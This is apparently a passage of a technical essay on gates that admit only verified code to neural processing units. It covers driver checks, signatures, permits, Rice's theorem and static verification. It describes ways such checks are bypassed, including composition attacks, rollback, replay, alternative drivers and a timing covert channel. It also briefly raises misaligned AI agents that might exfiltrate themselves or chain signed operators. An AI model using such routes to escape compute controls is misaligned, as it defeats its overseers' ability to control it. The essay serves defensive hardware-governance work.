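# Admitting only verified code to a neural processing unit: instruction checks enforced at the accelerator

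## What a neural processing unit executes and what it means to admit code

A neural processing unit (NPU) is a processor specialised for the matrix and vector arithmetic of neural networks. Many laptops and phones have a small one on the same chip as the CPU. NPUs are a type of accelerator, as are GPUs and Google's TPUs. The host (the CPU with its framework, compiler and driver) prepares every program and submits it to the NPU, which runs what it receives.

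A gate is a component that would act at that last step. It decides whether an instruction sequence is admissible, meaning that a stated policy permits it to execute, and can stop inadmissible instructions from reaching the compute units. Nobody has publicly documented a complete gate of this kind in service. The idea appears in hardware-governance proposals, in patents on hardware that requires a permit before execution, and in research on NPU security. One of the proposals, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), describes an "interlock" that would route all executable instructions through a compliance processor. Citations between these literatures look sparse, though the evidence is thin. None of the memo's seven numbered references is a work on NPU security, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard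 for defending AI laboratories against hostile states, does cite an NPU paper.

### From a framework call to the compute units

Intel has published enough about the NPU in its laptop processors to follow one job all the way down. Take the multiplication of two matrices A and B, each 1,024 × 1,024 and made of 8-bit integers. Every entry of the result C is a sum of products,

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik · B_kj,

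so the job needs 1,024³ multiply-accumulate operations, about 1.07 billion. Intel (2026), in the datasheet for its Core Series 3 processors, describes an NPU with a single compute tile, which holds roughly four thousand 8-bit multiply-accumulate units, two programmable signal processors and 2 MB of memory close to them. At one operation per unit per cycle the arithmetic would take some 262,000 cycles. Memory is the tighter limit. A and B occupy 1 MB each, which fills the tile's memory and leaves no room for C.

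That memory is a scratchpad, which is fast on-chip storage without the automatic bookkeeping of a cache. As Chips and Cheese's *Intel Meteor Lake’s NPU* (2024) explains for an earlier model, the hardware doesn't track which main-memory data the scratchpad contains, so software has to move everything in explicitly. It does this through direct memory access (DMA) engines, which read and write memory without the CPU copying the data. For the example, a compiler might cut each matrix into sixteen 256 × 256 blocks of 64 KB each and schedule 64 block products, with copies in before the arithmetic and copies out after it. An NPU program therefore consists in large part of scheduled copies. This matters for security because a copy with the wrong address can leak or overwrite a secret without any arithmetic.

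The route starts when an application calls a function to pass a model to OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running neural networks, and names the NPU as the target. At this point the model is a graph, with nodes for the operations (here a single matrix multiplication) and edges for the arrays that pass between them. It contains no hardware instructions. The application and anyone with write access to the model file can change it freely.

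A compiler then turns the graph into a binary, usually called a blob. According to OpenVINO's *NPU Device* documentation, the compiler converts the model into a proprietary format and schedules the layers and memory transfers. Since release 2026.1, the preferred compiler has been a library in the OpenVINO package, with the driver's own compiler as a fallback. Such a library runs with the application's privileges, so whoever controls the application also controls the compiler. OpenVINO also caches blobs for reuse and can import blobs compiled elsewhere. The documentation advises against imports in production, but the reason it gives is compatibility between versions. An application can supply its own encryption routine for stored blobs. The documentation's example is an XOR codec, which hides a blob from casual reading but can't prove that it is unchanged.

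Next, the software on the application's side fills a command buffer, a block of memory listing what the NPU should do, and asks the operating-system kernel to submit it. The commit that added this step to the Linux kernel's *accel/ivpu* driver describes the request as a list of handles, one for each memory buffer. The driver looks up the handles, pins their memory where necessary, and counts references to each buffer while the job exists.

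Intel publishes the driver's source, so its checks on submissions are easy to inspect. The driver rejects a submission that specifies an engine other than the compute engine, an invalid priority, or a number of buffers outside the range 1 to 65,535. The commands must start inside their buffer at a multiple of eight bytes, and no other job may be using that buffer. The submitting context (the driver's record of one client and its memory mappings) must exist and have no outstanding memory faults. The source file containing these checks has no code that reads the commands themselves.

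If the checks pass, the driver writes a command descriptor into a queue, a 4 KB ring in memory that it allocated for itself. According to Intel's header file for the interface between host and device, the descriptor is 64 bytes long and contains the command buffer's address, a job number, some flags and bookkeeping fields. The driver then rings the "doorbell" by writing to a device register, which signals that a queue has new work. This write identifies the queue and contains no part of the program. An ordinary application can edit the queue or ring the doorbell only through the driver. Anyone who controls the operating-system kernel can do both directly and skip the driver's checks.

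Any gate has to account for the descriptor holding an address rather than the commands themselves. The commands stay where the application put them, and the driver's submission code neither copies them nor withdraws the application's access. If a checker read and approved the buffer just before the doorbell, the application could still overwrite the commands before the NPU fetched them.

After the doorbell, the program is handled by firmware, which is vendor software running on a small controller inside the device. On this NPU the controller is a 64-bit RISC-V microcontroller called the scheduler, which, according to Intel, handles all communications from the host. It takes the descriptor from the queue, follows the address to the commands, and dispatches tasks to the tile through hardware task queues, with barriers to keep them in order. The multiplication now runs as a series of small hardware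 tasks. DMA engines bring in blocks of A and B, the multiply-accumulate array processes them, and DMA engines carry blocks of C back to main memory. When the work is done, the driver receives a message with the job number.

The vendor can change the firmware with an update. A host that cannot modify the firmware can still influence it through messages defined in the Intel header, which reset the engine, preempt running jobs, and suspend or resume queues. A queue slot can also hold an "inline command" in place of a job, and the scheduler executes that command itself. One such command writes a host-supplied value to a host-supplied address. It is meant to let jobs signal to one another that they have finished, but a gate that inspected only jobs would let it through unexamined.

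### Descriptors and ordinary code

How hard it is to check a program depends on which compute unit will run it. Intel's *Lunar Lake AI Hardware Accelerators* (2024) divides each compute engine into two parts. One contains multiply-accumulate (MAC) arrays and fixed-function hardware, and the other contains programmable digital signal processors (DSPs).

Fixed-function hardware takes descriptors, which are records with fields such as the addresses, dimensions and number format of an operation built into the chip. A descriptor has no loops or branches, so its possible behaviours are the possible settings of its fields, and a checker can compare each field with a limit. For one block product, the checker would verify that the blocks of A and B lie in memory that this job may read, and that a 256 × 256 result fits in the space set aside for it. An NPU with only fixed-function units would need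 only checks of this sort, at least for single operations.

Programmable cores run ordinary code. On Intel's NPU, these are the two signal processors in each tile, which Intel calls SHAVE. They execute kernels (small programs that run on the accelerator) for operations that the fixed blocks do not cover. A kernel can calculate an address inside a loop from data that arrives only when it runs, so a checker that has only the code may be unable to tell where the kernel will write. Intel's NPU therefore needs two kinds of checking, even though a plain matrix multiplication might never use the programmable cores.

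The Linux documentation for AMD's NPU, *AMD NPU* (Santan, 2024), describes a grid of compute tiles, each with its own program memory and a VLIW processor, which issues several operations in one long instruction. An application includes two binaries. The first, called an overlay, contains the executables for the tiles and the settings for the connections between them. The second, called ctrlcode, is a sequence of operations that the NPU's microcontroller executes to run the overlay and start the DMA transfers.

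The firmware on that microcontroller is signed, and AMD's security processor loads it. But the firmware executes whatever ctrlcode the application has copied into a 64 MB instruction buffer, and the application keeps its own mapping of that buffer. The signature therefore doesn't cover the ctrlcode. AMD relies on isolation instead, giving each workload its own columns of the grid and its own view of host memory. This limits what a bad program can reach but does not stop it from running.

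### What admission decides

Whether code is admissible cannot depend on the code alone. The decision is a function of four things,

admit(c, o, s, u) → yes or no,

where c is the code, meaning the exact bytes and descriptors that the device will execute; o is the operands, meaning the addresses, sizes and values on which the code will act; s is the state of the device, including what its memories contain and what it has already run; and u is the submitter, the program or person on whose behalf the job runs. In a gate that fails closed, "no" is also the answer whenever the check crashes, errs or cannot finish.

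Without any one of the four, the decision will be wrong in some cases. A command that copies 64 KB from one address to another is routine if it fetches a block of A, and theft if it fetches another user's model. Only the operands and the submitter distinguish these cases. State is the one people forget. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which presents a secure NPU design prototyped on reconfigurable chips, notes that a compromised compiler can produce code that reads the scratchpad before writing to it. Byte-for-byte identical code can read nothing of interest from a freshly cleared scratchpad, yet read whatever someone else's job left behind if it runs straight after that job. A published attack called LeftoverLocals recovered data from accelerators' local memory in this way, and its demonstration eavesdropped on another user's session with a language model.

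Under this definition, Intel's driver checks only a small part of the tuple: some operands (the offset and the number of buffers), a little state (a full queue, earlier memory faults) and the submitter's context. It does not check c. These checks suit the driver's job of keeping a shared device usable, but they fall far short of a gate.

People who propose to "verify" accelerator code can mean any of three questions:

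- **Who made this code?** A signature or a list of approved hashes can answer this without any understanding of what the code does.
- **What will it do?** This takes analysis of the code and its operands, and the author's identity is irrelevant to it.
- **Is this step allowed now?** The answer depends on the state of the device and on the submitter, and it can change from one moment to the next while the code stays the same.

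A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the other two. Suppose a trusted vendor signs an operator that copies an array to host memory so that users can receive their results. Its origin is legitimate, and analysis would confirm that it copies exactly what it is told to copy. But a hostile driver could call it just after the model's decrypted weights arrive in device memory and point it at them. The approved operator would then copy the weights off the chip.

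Thiergart and colleagues describe this danger as a composition attack, in which someone combines small, individually authorised operations into a channel for stealing data. Their control SI-7(15) touches on all three questions. It requires accelerators to verify a cryptographic signature on all code before execution, including the "operator binaries" that make up a workload. It also requires the organisation to prevent composition attacks, for example by using firmware that permits operations only in an approved sequence, or by restricting workloads to large fused kernels verified not to leak data, singly or in combination. The requirement appears in a preliminary draft, version 0.1, which also reports that current implementations have no mechanism against composition attacks.

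The prototype by Feng and colleagues mainly checks the origin of code. Its code verifier hashes a task's code and compares the result, called a measurement, with the value the user expects. A second module performs a limited check of state by confirming that the processor cores assigned to the task have the layout requested for it. Both checks apply only to tasks marked secure. Other tasks get no software check, and hardware isolates them from the secure ones.

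### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for mechanisms like this since long before NPUs. It comes from Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The worry was a user with legitimate access who writes a hostile program. Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a checker that compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. He drew the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted actions in the cells. The reference monitor is the concept. For the hardware and software that implement it in a real machine he had a separate name, the reference validation mechanism, and he set it three requirements:

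1. It must be tamper-proof. If an attacker can alter the checker, its verdicts are worthless.
2. It must always be invoked. If some group of programs can run without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same requirements themselves.
3. It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness somebody can assure. Otherwise there is no way to know that the other two hold.

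The report has a good argument for the third requirement. The Air Force already used "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them. A team that succeeds has found a flaw, but Anderson argued that if it fails, the system's security is still unknown. Confidence has to come from examining the mechanism completely, which people can do only if it is small.

He tested a Honeywell machine of the time against the requirements. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, which worked until a program requested input or output from the operating system. Most of the operating system ran with the confinement switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system was also too large to serve as the checker itself, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

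Intel's driver isn't designed to be a gate, and it would fail as one in much the same way. The source file that handles submissions has about 1,150 lines, which a patient reader could get through in a day. But the driver runs inside the operating-system kernel, and a flaw anywhere in the kernel could let an attacker change the driver or write to the doorbell without it. The trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold, is therefore the whole kernel and not just that file. The scheduler inside the NPU is a more promising place for a check because every communication from the host already passes through it. The scheduler's firmware would then have to meet the three requirements instead of the driver.

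These requirements are the test for every design that follows. Anderson acknowledged that the concept assumes the system identifies its users correctly, the hardware works, and someone else handles physical security.

### Three adversaries

Whether a gate passes the test depends on who is attacking it. Three adversaries matter here, and they enter the route at different points.

An **untrusted program** is an application with ordinary permission to use the NPU. It controls the graph, the blob and the contents of the command buffer, and must go through the driver for everything else. It corresponds to the malicious user of 1972. Commercial NPUs already have some defences against such programs. Intel's NPU, for example, has its own memory-management unit, and another sits between the device and main memory, so programs sharing the NPU cannot read each other's data in main memory. LeftoverLocals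 showed on other accelerators that protecting main memory does not automatically protect the scratchpad.

A **compromised host** is a much stronger adversary. The attacker controls the operating-system kernel, and with it the driver, the queues and the doorbell, so checks in the driver offer no protection. Feng and colleagues design for something close to this. They do not trust the driver, the scheduler, the machine-learning framework or the compiler, but they do rely on a small monitor in a protected part of the CPU. Thiergart and colleagues go further and want the accelerator to be its own security domain, with memory rules that the host cannot override even with full privileges.

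An AI agent that obtained administrator rights on a server would have the powers just described, and its commands would arrive through the same registers as any other user's. Thiergart and colleagues treat misaligned or compromised models, which might sabotage research or copy themselves out, as a distinct kind of insider threat. Their draft contains no measures specific to this threat, on the grounds that the defences against states largely overlap with those it would require. That seems right for a gate, but an AI intruder makes the composition of operators harder to ignore, because an agent confined to signed operators could still choose which of them to run, on what data and in what order.

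The last adversary is the **chip's owner**, who has physical access and unlimited time, and may own laboratory equipment. Research on NPU security mostly excludes this adversary or considers only some of their abilities. Feng and colleagues exclude physical attacks. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026), like several earlier papers, assumes that attackers can read or alter anything in off-chip memory and on the buses, including by physical means, but that nobody can observe or tamper with the inside of the accelerator. That assumption is sensible when the aim is to protect a customer's model from its surroundings, but less so for a gate, because the person with physical access may be the one whose computations the policy restricts.

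The *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* memo addresses that situation. It aims to let governments rely on rules about AI training that apply to chips in a rival's hands, so it requires that no technically viable bypass exist, even by sophisticated physical tampering, unless the attempt leaves the device permanently inoperable. Thiergart and colleagues also ask for tamper protection around the compute cores and their memory, but they assume the owner is the laboratory under attack, whose guards and locked rooms help protect the gate. A gate that is adequate for such a laboratory could be quite inadequate for a treaty, which has to be enforced against the chip's owner.

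## Admitting code by signature or hash

The simplest gate checks only that someone has already approved a program's exact bytes, without analyzing what the program does. Operating systems have long checked ordinary software this way, so the method is mature. On Apple's computers, at least one widely sold NPU appears to run only code that has passed such a check.

### The check, step by step

The gate identifies a program by its cryptographic hash. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Whoever approves the code c can add its hash, H(c), to an allowlist, a table of approved hashes that the gate checks. Alternatively, they can sign H(c) with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, but nobody can forge it without the private key.

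A gate that checks signatures stores a single public key and can accept a kernel written years after the chip left the factory, whereas an allowlist gate needs a new table for every new kernel. Approval is easier to withdraw with an allowlist, because the approver just deletes an entry. A signature stays mathematically valid forever, so the gate needs another way to reject code that the approver no longer allows.

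For a kernel on its way to an NPU, the whole check looks like this:

1. Copy the program into memory that the submitter cannot write to, and compute its hash there.
2. Verify the approver's signature over the hash, or look for the hash in the allowlist.
3. Compare the program's version number with the lowest version still allowed, and its hash with a list of revoked programs.
4. If every test passes, put the program in the hardware queue. If any test fails or cannot finish, discard the program and leave the queue alone.

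The version number has to be part of the signed message. Otherwise an attacker could relabel an old program as a new one.

Apple's *Trust caches* describes a working allowlist of this kind, although it covers code for the CPU. Macs with Apple's own chips hold a sorted table with one hash for every executable in the operating system. When one of these executables starts, macOS hashes its signing record and looks for that hash in the table. A program that carries the operating system's identifier must be in the table to run, even if Apple has signed it.

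### Old programs and reused permits

Apple's reason for requiring both is an attack called rollback. Suppose version 3 of a signed copy kernel has a bug that lets it write past the end of its output buffer, and version 4 fixes the bug. Both signatures are valid. An attacker who kept a copy of version 3 can submit it and exploit the bug as if the fix had never happened. Apple ties its main table to one version of macOS, so genuine Apple programs from an older release fail the lookup. (The developer tools, which Apple ships separately, escape this form of revocation.)

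A gate without a complete table can store a minimum version instead, here 4. If it stores that number on an ordinary disk, the attacker can restore an older copy of the disk and return the minimum to 3. The number should therefore be kept in a monotonic counter, which is protected storage whose value can never decrease, even when the power fails.

Replay is a separate problem that arises when the approver wants to allow a single run of a program rather than every run. For example, a treaty inspector might allow a particular training job to run once on a particular chip. The approval is then a permit, a signed message that the host presents with the job. An attacker who records the permit can present it again the next day, with a valid signature and a current version number.

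If the approver is online, a nonce solves this. The gate picks a random number that it has never used, sends it to the approver, accepts only a permit that contains the number, and then deletes it. If the approver issues permits in advance, the gate can't supply a nonce. The approver can number the permits instead, and the gate accepts only a permit whose number is higher than the last one it accepted. That last number has to survive a restart, so it needs a monotonic counter too. A minor drawback is that if permit 7 arrives before permit 6, the gate rejects permit 6.

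Put together, a job may run only if the signature is valid for the message

(H(c), d, v, e, n)

and d is this device, v ≥ v_min, e = e_now, and n > n_last. Here v is the version and n the permit's number. Without d, one permit would work once on each of a thousand chips. The remaining field, e, is a revocation epoch, a number that the approver raises to cancel all outstanding permits at once. A gate that an attacker has cut off from the network will not receive the new epoch, so permits also need an expiry time, and the gate needs a clock that the attacker cannot set back.

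### Apple's Neural Engine

Apple does not publish how it admits programs to the Apple Neural Engine, the NPU in recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. Most of the public detail comes from Spencer Bryngelson, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin who reverse-engineered the software on his own Macs. *ANEForge* (Bryngelson, 2026) presents a Python package that runs programs on the engine without Core ML, Apple's official framework. A companion guide documents the engine.

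In the chapter *Security and isolation*, Bryngelson reports three checks that the macOS driver performs before a program reaches the engine. The driver verifies a cryptographic signature over the compiled program. It checks the program's file on disk against the trust cache and confirms that the program in memory came from that file. Finally, it compares the code-signing identity of the submitting application with that of the application that loaded the program, so that one application cannot attach to another's program. In the notation of the previous section, the first two checks concern the code c and the third concerns the submitter u. The engine's firmware then tests only bounds, overlaps and types, and computes no hashes.

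The signature cannot cover everything the engine executes. According to *Provenance*, an appendix that grades the guide's evidence, the program loader writes some values into descriptor fields at load time and accepts shapes and strides within a range. Those values don't exist when the signer signs the code. The firmware's structural tests are presumably meant to catch bad values.

The same appendix lists the three checks as read from decompiled code, so Bryngelson found the functions but did not test each one. He did observe, on an M1, that the driver refuses to load a program the user built. This is good evidence that something in the driver rejects such programs, but it doesn't show which check did it.

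#### Who signs

Bryngelson also found that any user can write a new network and run it on the engine, which seems hard to reconcile with this. The application needs no entitlement (a special permission that Apple grants through an application's signature), and the system's protections stay on. If the driver requires a signature on every program, these new programs must be getting signed without anyone at Apple having seen them.

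The signer is a background process on the Mac itself, called aned. Bryngelson's *Entitlement boundary* explains that the application describes its network in an intermediate language and passes the description to aned, which has it compiled, signs the result and returns a program that the driver will load. The application can then run the program any number of times, but it never produces the binary itself.

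Opening the device requires an entitlement, and according to *Kernel driver and IOKit ABI* only two programs on the system hold it, aned and a counterpart that runs for each user. An ordinary application has aned open the device on its behalf and receives a reference to the loaded program. Some outside support comes from the developers of tinygrad, a small machine-learning framework, who had to patch the entitlement check on their own machines to submit compiled programs directly to the engine in 2020 and 2021.

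The chapter on the driver also lists an entitlement, held by 18 of Apple's own programs, for compiling and loading through aned. ANEForge works without it, and a working program is better evidence of what aned requires than the list is, but it is unclear why aned accepts the request. It is also unclear how a file that aned has just written can pass a check against the trust cache. Apple's main table becomes read-only soon after startup, and the additional tables that macOS can load later need a signature from Apple. The file's location may matter, since the compiler writes to a directory that ordinary programs cannot change.

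Apple's signature on a user's network therefore means that Apple's compiler made this program on this machine. In effect, any program the compiler accepts is admitted. Bryngelson tried all 166 operators in the intermediate language, and 116 compiled and ran. ANEForge also writes the compiler's internal network description directly to reach hardware layers that Apple's public tools never use, and aned signs those programs too.

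#### What Apple's own documents add

Apple's *Operating system integrity* neither confirms nor contradicts any of this, because it does not mention programs for the Neural Engine. It does cover coprocessor firmware, which the Mac loads into protected memory at startup. On iPhones and Apple's other devices, the hardware helps ensure that only signed and trusted code executes. Apple exempts the Mac because macOS "is designed to run any code". If Bryngelson is right, a Mac's owner can run handwritten machine code on its CPU but not on its NPU.

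Apple's three checks apply only while its macOS driver controls the engine. A compromised host can bypass them, and the owner can avoid them more easily by starting a different operating system. Developers in the Asahi Linux effort wrote an open driver for the engine, and under Linux none of the three checks runs. Their tools convert programs that Apple's compiler produced, so they have not demonstrated handwritten instructions. On the newer M5, programs also run inside an isolated component that Apple calls an exclave.

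### Intel and AMD

Intel's Linux driver does not read the commands it submits, and the way Linux distributions package Intel's software also suggests that the NPU accepts programs Intel has not signed. The announcement *IntelⓇ Neural Processing Unit (NPU) Driver Snap Available for Accelerating AIML Workloads* describes one package with the device firmware, a driver library and a compiler. In *Figuring out NPU support in Fedora*, a Fedora contributor lists the compiler as a component that Fedora can build independently. A compiler that volunteers build from source cannot contain Intel's secret signing key, so if the NPU runs what that compiler produces, it runs programs without Intel's signature.

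This is an inference from packaging. A better, direct test would be to change a few bytes in a compiled blob and see whether the NPU still accepts it.

The evidence for AMD is more direct. Its NPU has signed firmware that executes unsigned control code from the application, and people write their own kernels for it. ZimaSpace's *ZimaOS on AMD Ryzen AI MAX+ 395 NPU*, a post by a company that sells home servers, describes an attempt to run a Llama language model with IRON, a toolchain for programming the NPU close to the hardware. The model processed the prompt but stalled when generating text. A vendor's blog is a weak source on security, but this post is decent evidence that customers can run their own code on the chip.

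Leaving user code unsigned is reasonable for a product that developers are supposed to program. Requiring signatures would take away AMD users' ability to run unsigned code, which Apple's users never had.

### Permits for a single action

A signed program can run any number of times. Two documents from 2026, each written by one person, propose a narrower permit that covers one action for a short time.

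In April 2026 the US patent office granted Yong Bok Lee a patent on NOVACOV, an architecture that requires an AI agent to obtain a permit before it can use a device or send data over a network. Under the patent's first claim, software in a read-only protected area verifies that the agent's approved rules appear in an append-only log, and a licensing component checks the agent's licence and collects signatures from a required number of approvers. The system then issues a short-lived permit (five minutes in the patent's example) that names its user. Each evaluation includes a nonce and a monotonic counter to guard against replay.

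Lee claims three possible places to check the permit: in the driver before it writes to the doorbell, in the device's firmware before it dispatches work, or in a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. In the driver version, if the permit is missing, expired or revoked, the driver doesn't write to the doorbell and the NPU never starts the job.

The log protects against an attacker rolling back the rules themselves, which a version number on each kernel would not detect. The gate requires a recent signed summary of the log and proof that each new summary extends the previous one. An attacker cannot pass off last year's rules as current, provided the gate's clock is right.

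However, NOVACOV has a central weakness as a gate for instructions, because its permits are not tied to specific code. The patent's list of fields covered by the permit's signature includes the rules, the licence, the expiry time, the user, the nonce and the counter, but not a hash of the kernel or the command buffer. Another claim describes comparing a "behavioral profile" of each request with the rules, but the profile consists of coarse measures, such as the class of instruction, that two quite different kernels could share. An agent with a valid permit could therefore ring the doorbell for a kernel that no approver has seen. Adding H(c) to the permit would fix this. Lee reports no prototype or measurements, and a US patent does not require a working model.

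*Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) ties permits to actions much more tightly. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the internet's standards body, and it expires in March 2027. Each permit contains a digest of the exact action, so it no longer works if someone changes the amount of a payment or the destination of a file. A second component, placed where the action would take effect, verifies the permit again, checks the current revocation epoch, and uses up the permit in the same step that releases the action. Whoever presents the permit must also prove possession of a secret key, so a thief cannot use a stolen copy without that key.

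Das's draft, however, checks actions such as payments, tool calls, writes to memory stores, and data leaving an accelerator, rather than the code being loaded onto it. The accelerator may have finished its work by the time the check happens. That timing works for a policy about which data may leave the chip, but it is too late for a policy about which training runs may happen at all.

Das built a reference implementation in Python that passes all 58 of its tests, including one in which 100 simultaneous attempts to use the same permit produce exactly one success. A complete check took a median of 0.39 milliseconds over 5,000 runs, excluding network traffic. Das acknowledges that this is not a hardware boundary, because the checker, the holder of the permit and the guarded exit are all objects in ordinary software.

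Das lists a limitation that would also apply to a hardware version of the design. The code uses up the permit before performing the action, so a crash between the two steps leaves the permit used up and the action undone. The reverse order would risk performing the action twice. A gate that fails closed has to use up the permit first, so users need some way to request a replacement after a crash.

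### Programs compiled at run time

Allowlists suit a device that runs ten known models, but they suit machine learning in general poorly because frameworks keep compiling new programs as people work. Apple's engine stores compiled programs under a key that depends on the network's structure, its weights and the compiler's options, so changing one weight changes the key (see *Software stack*). A researcher who retrains a model every hour produces a new binary every hour, and nobody can approve its hash in advance.

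Apple signs whatever the compiler produces. This works only if users cannot tamper with the compiler, so Apple runs it in a separate sandboxed service to which ordinary programs have no alternative. The path where the compiled output is stored includes the operating system's build number, so after an update the system should recompile everything and stop using the old compiler's output. This gives modest protection against rollback.

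The drawback is how much code everyone now has to trust. Bryngelson's decompiled copy of Apple's compiler runs to 4.1 million lines. Decompiled code is longer than source code, but Anderson thought an operating system of 300,000 instructions was already far beyond verification. If the policy only requires programs to come from this compiler, keeping the compiler intact is enough. But if the policy relies on the compiler to reject dangerous programs, any bug in those 4.1 million lines might let one through.

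**Signing templates** does not involve the compiler. The approver signs one matrix-multiplication kernel with blanks for the dimensions and addresses and a permitted range for each blank. At launch, the gate verifies the signature once and then checks that the values filled in are within those ranges. The shape and stride ranges in Apple's program format look like a limited version of this.

A cruder method is to approve a few fixed sizes and pad the data to fit. Core ML does roughly this for variable shapes, compiling a small set of sizes ahead of time. To cover texts of up to 4,096 tokens with sizes that double from 128, the approver would sign six kernels. A text of 2,049 tokens would then run in the largest one, and almost half of the input would be padding. Templates are also only as safe as the checks on the values that fill their blanks, because a signed copy kernel will copy from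 whatever address the host supplies.

**Forbidding new programs** is the strictest choice, and it has few drawbacks for some machines. A data centre that serves the same few models for months could load a handful of large precompiled kernels, which is close to what Thiergart and colleagues suggest. In a research laboratory, where engineers write new kernels every day, I expect the ban would erode. Approvals would pile up, somebody would automate them, and the laboratory would again be signing whatever the compiler produces.

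### What the check costs

Suppose a host launches 10,000 kernels a second and one signature check takes 100 microseconds. These are illustrative figures, but the arithmetic is unforgiving:

10,000 × 100 µs = 1 s.

Verifying signatures would take up all of the gate's time. If the gate instead verifies each kernel once and stores the result, and each lookup takes 100 nanoseconds, then 10,000 lookups per second take 10,000 × 100 ns = 1 ms, or 0.1% of the time.

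A rate of 10,000 launches a second is plausible. Bryngelson measured a minimum of about 74 microseconds for a call to the Neural Engine on an M5 Pro, which would allow about 13,500 calls a second. In a sustained loop, each call took 195 microseconds, or about 5,100 calls a second. Adding a 100-microsecond check to the fastest call would more than double its duration. At Das's 0.39 milliseconds per permit, a fresh permit for each of 10,000 launches would take 3.9 seconds of processing for every second of work. Hardware might be much faster than Python, but permits make more sense for whole jobs than for single kernels.

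A compiler can also reduce the number of checks, along with other overheads, by merging operations into larger programs. On the M5 Pro, a program with 128 small operations took the same 74 microseconds as a program with one.

A gate that remembers its verdicts must control the memory that holds the approved program. Otherwise it has to hash the program again at every launch. At 2 GB per second, hashing a 64 KB kernel takes about 33 microseconds, so at 10,000 launches per second, hashing would take about a third of every second. Revocation must also apply to stored verdicts. The method with the least overhead is to store the epoch with each verdict and compare it with the current epoch at launch.

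Apple's driver checks a program when it loads and seems not to check it again. The application then refers to the loaded program by a number that the driver issued. When Bryngelson traced an M1, running a loaded program again caused no new call to the driver. If Apple revoked a program, a copy that was already loaded would presumably keep running until something unloaded it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

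If the private key is safe, a valid signature proves that the key's owner approved the code and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove how the code will behave, as two measured examples from the Neural Engine show.

Bryngelson generated random networks, ran them on Apple's Neural Engine and compared the results with a standard numerical library. He found six cases where Apple's compiler accepted a program but compiled it incorrectly. Since the driver loads only what aned has signed, those programs had valid signatures but computed wrong results.

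The other example involves programs that work as intended. Two processes on an M1 share one engine, which handles one request at a time. A small program that normally finished in about 152 microseconds took 355 when the other process was busy. One process could therefore send a message to the other by switching its own load on and off, and Bryngelson recovered 14 bits of a random 16-bit pattern this way. The test ran at 2.5 bits a second, but he estimates from the shortest bursts he could detect that 20 to 50 is practical. At 50 bits a second, leaking a gigabyte of model weights would take about five years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds. A list of approved hashes would not stop this, because each program is harmless by itself.

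A signature can be evidence of how code behaves if the signer examines the code first and signs only what passes. The gate still just computes a hash and looks it up, and the guarantee about behaviour is as reliable as the signer's examination.

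## Admitting code by analysing what it will do

A gate can also check the program itself, regardless of who wrote it. This approach, called static verification, needs a precise property, such as "every copy stays inside this job's buffers", and a way to establish that property before the program runs. The gate treats a stranger's newly compiled program the same as one from the vendor, so the constant recompiling that defeats allowlists is much less of a problem.

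### Checking one tile

The easiest case is a single DMA descriptor. Suppose it writes a tile, a rectangular piece of a larger array, into a buffer that occupies bytes 4096 to 8191. The tile starts at byte 4096 and has 16 rows of 64 bytes. Its stride, the distance from the start of one row to the start of the next, is 256 bytes. The last row starts 15 strides after the first, so the last byte written is

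4096 + 15 × 256 + 63 = 7999.

That is inside the buffer, and no row can start before the first one, so the gate admits the copy.

Now suppose the program reads the stride from data that arrives later, and the checker knows only that it lies between 0 and 1024. The worst case is

4096 + 15 × 1024 + 63 = 19519,

which is more than 11,000 bytes past the end. The gate can refuse the program, even though the real stride might always be 256. Or it can add a run-time test. Solving 4096 + 15s + 63 ≤ 8191 gives s ≤ 268 for whole numbers, so the test is a single comparison just before the copy.

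Even this small check is easy to get wrong. With a stride of 286,331,153, fifteen strides come to 2³² − 1. A checker that adds in 32 bits would wrap around, put the last byte at 4158 and admit the copy. An NPU with wider addresses would then spread the rows across four gigabytes.

### Rice's theorem

Code for programmable cores is harder to analyse because a kernel there can loop, branch and calculate its own addresses. A theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 also looks discouraging. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property.

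The argument turns any such algorithm into a solution to the halting problem, which Alan Turing had already proved unsolvable. Take any program M and input x. Write a new program that simulates M on x, throws away the result, and then writes outside its buffer. The new program breaks the rule exactly when M halts on x, so a perfect detector of out-of-bounds writes would also tell us whether M halts. (An out-of-bounds write is something a program does along the way rather than a property of the function it computes, but the same argument works.)

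Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every program in a fully general language. A gate can avoid this limit in two ways. It can reject any program it can't show to be safe, which turns away some safe programs but admits no unsafe ones. It can also accept only programs in a restricted form. Compiled neural networks often have arrays of fixed shape and loops with a fixed number of repetitions, so a checker can follow everything they do. The 1,024 × 1,024 matrix multiplication divided into 64 block products needs about 208 descriptors: two copies in and one multiplication for each product, and sixteen copies out. Checking each descriptor takes a few comparisons like those for the tile.

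The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real NPU, because an NPU's memory is finite and somebody could in principle try every state. But a 2 MB scratchpad alone has 2^(16,777,216) possible contents, so trying them all is impractical. Restricting the programs helps much more. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that decides whether two GPU kernels compute the same thing. Volta never wrongly declares two kernels equivalent, and for a defined class of kernels it always finds the equivalence if there is one. The paper applies Volta to convolutions, matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention, which make up much of the work in a language model.

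### Intel's graphics command parser

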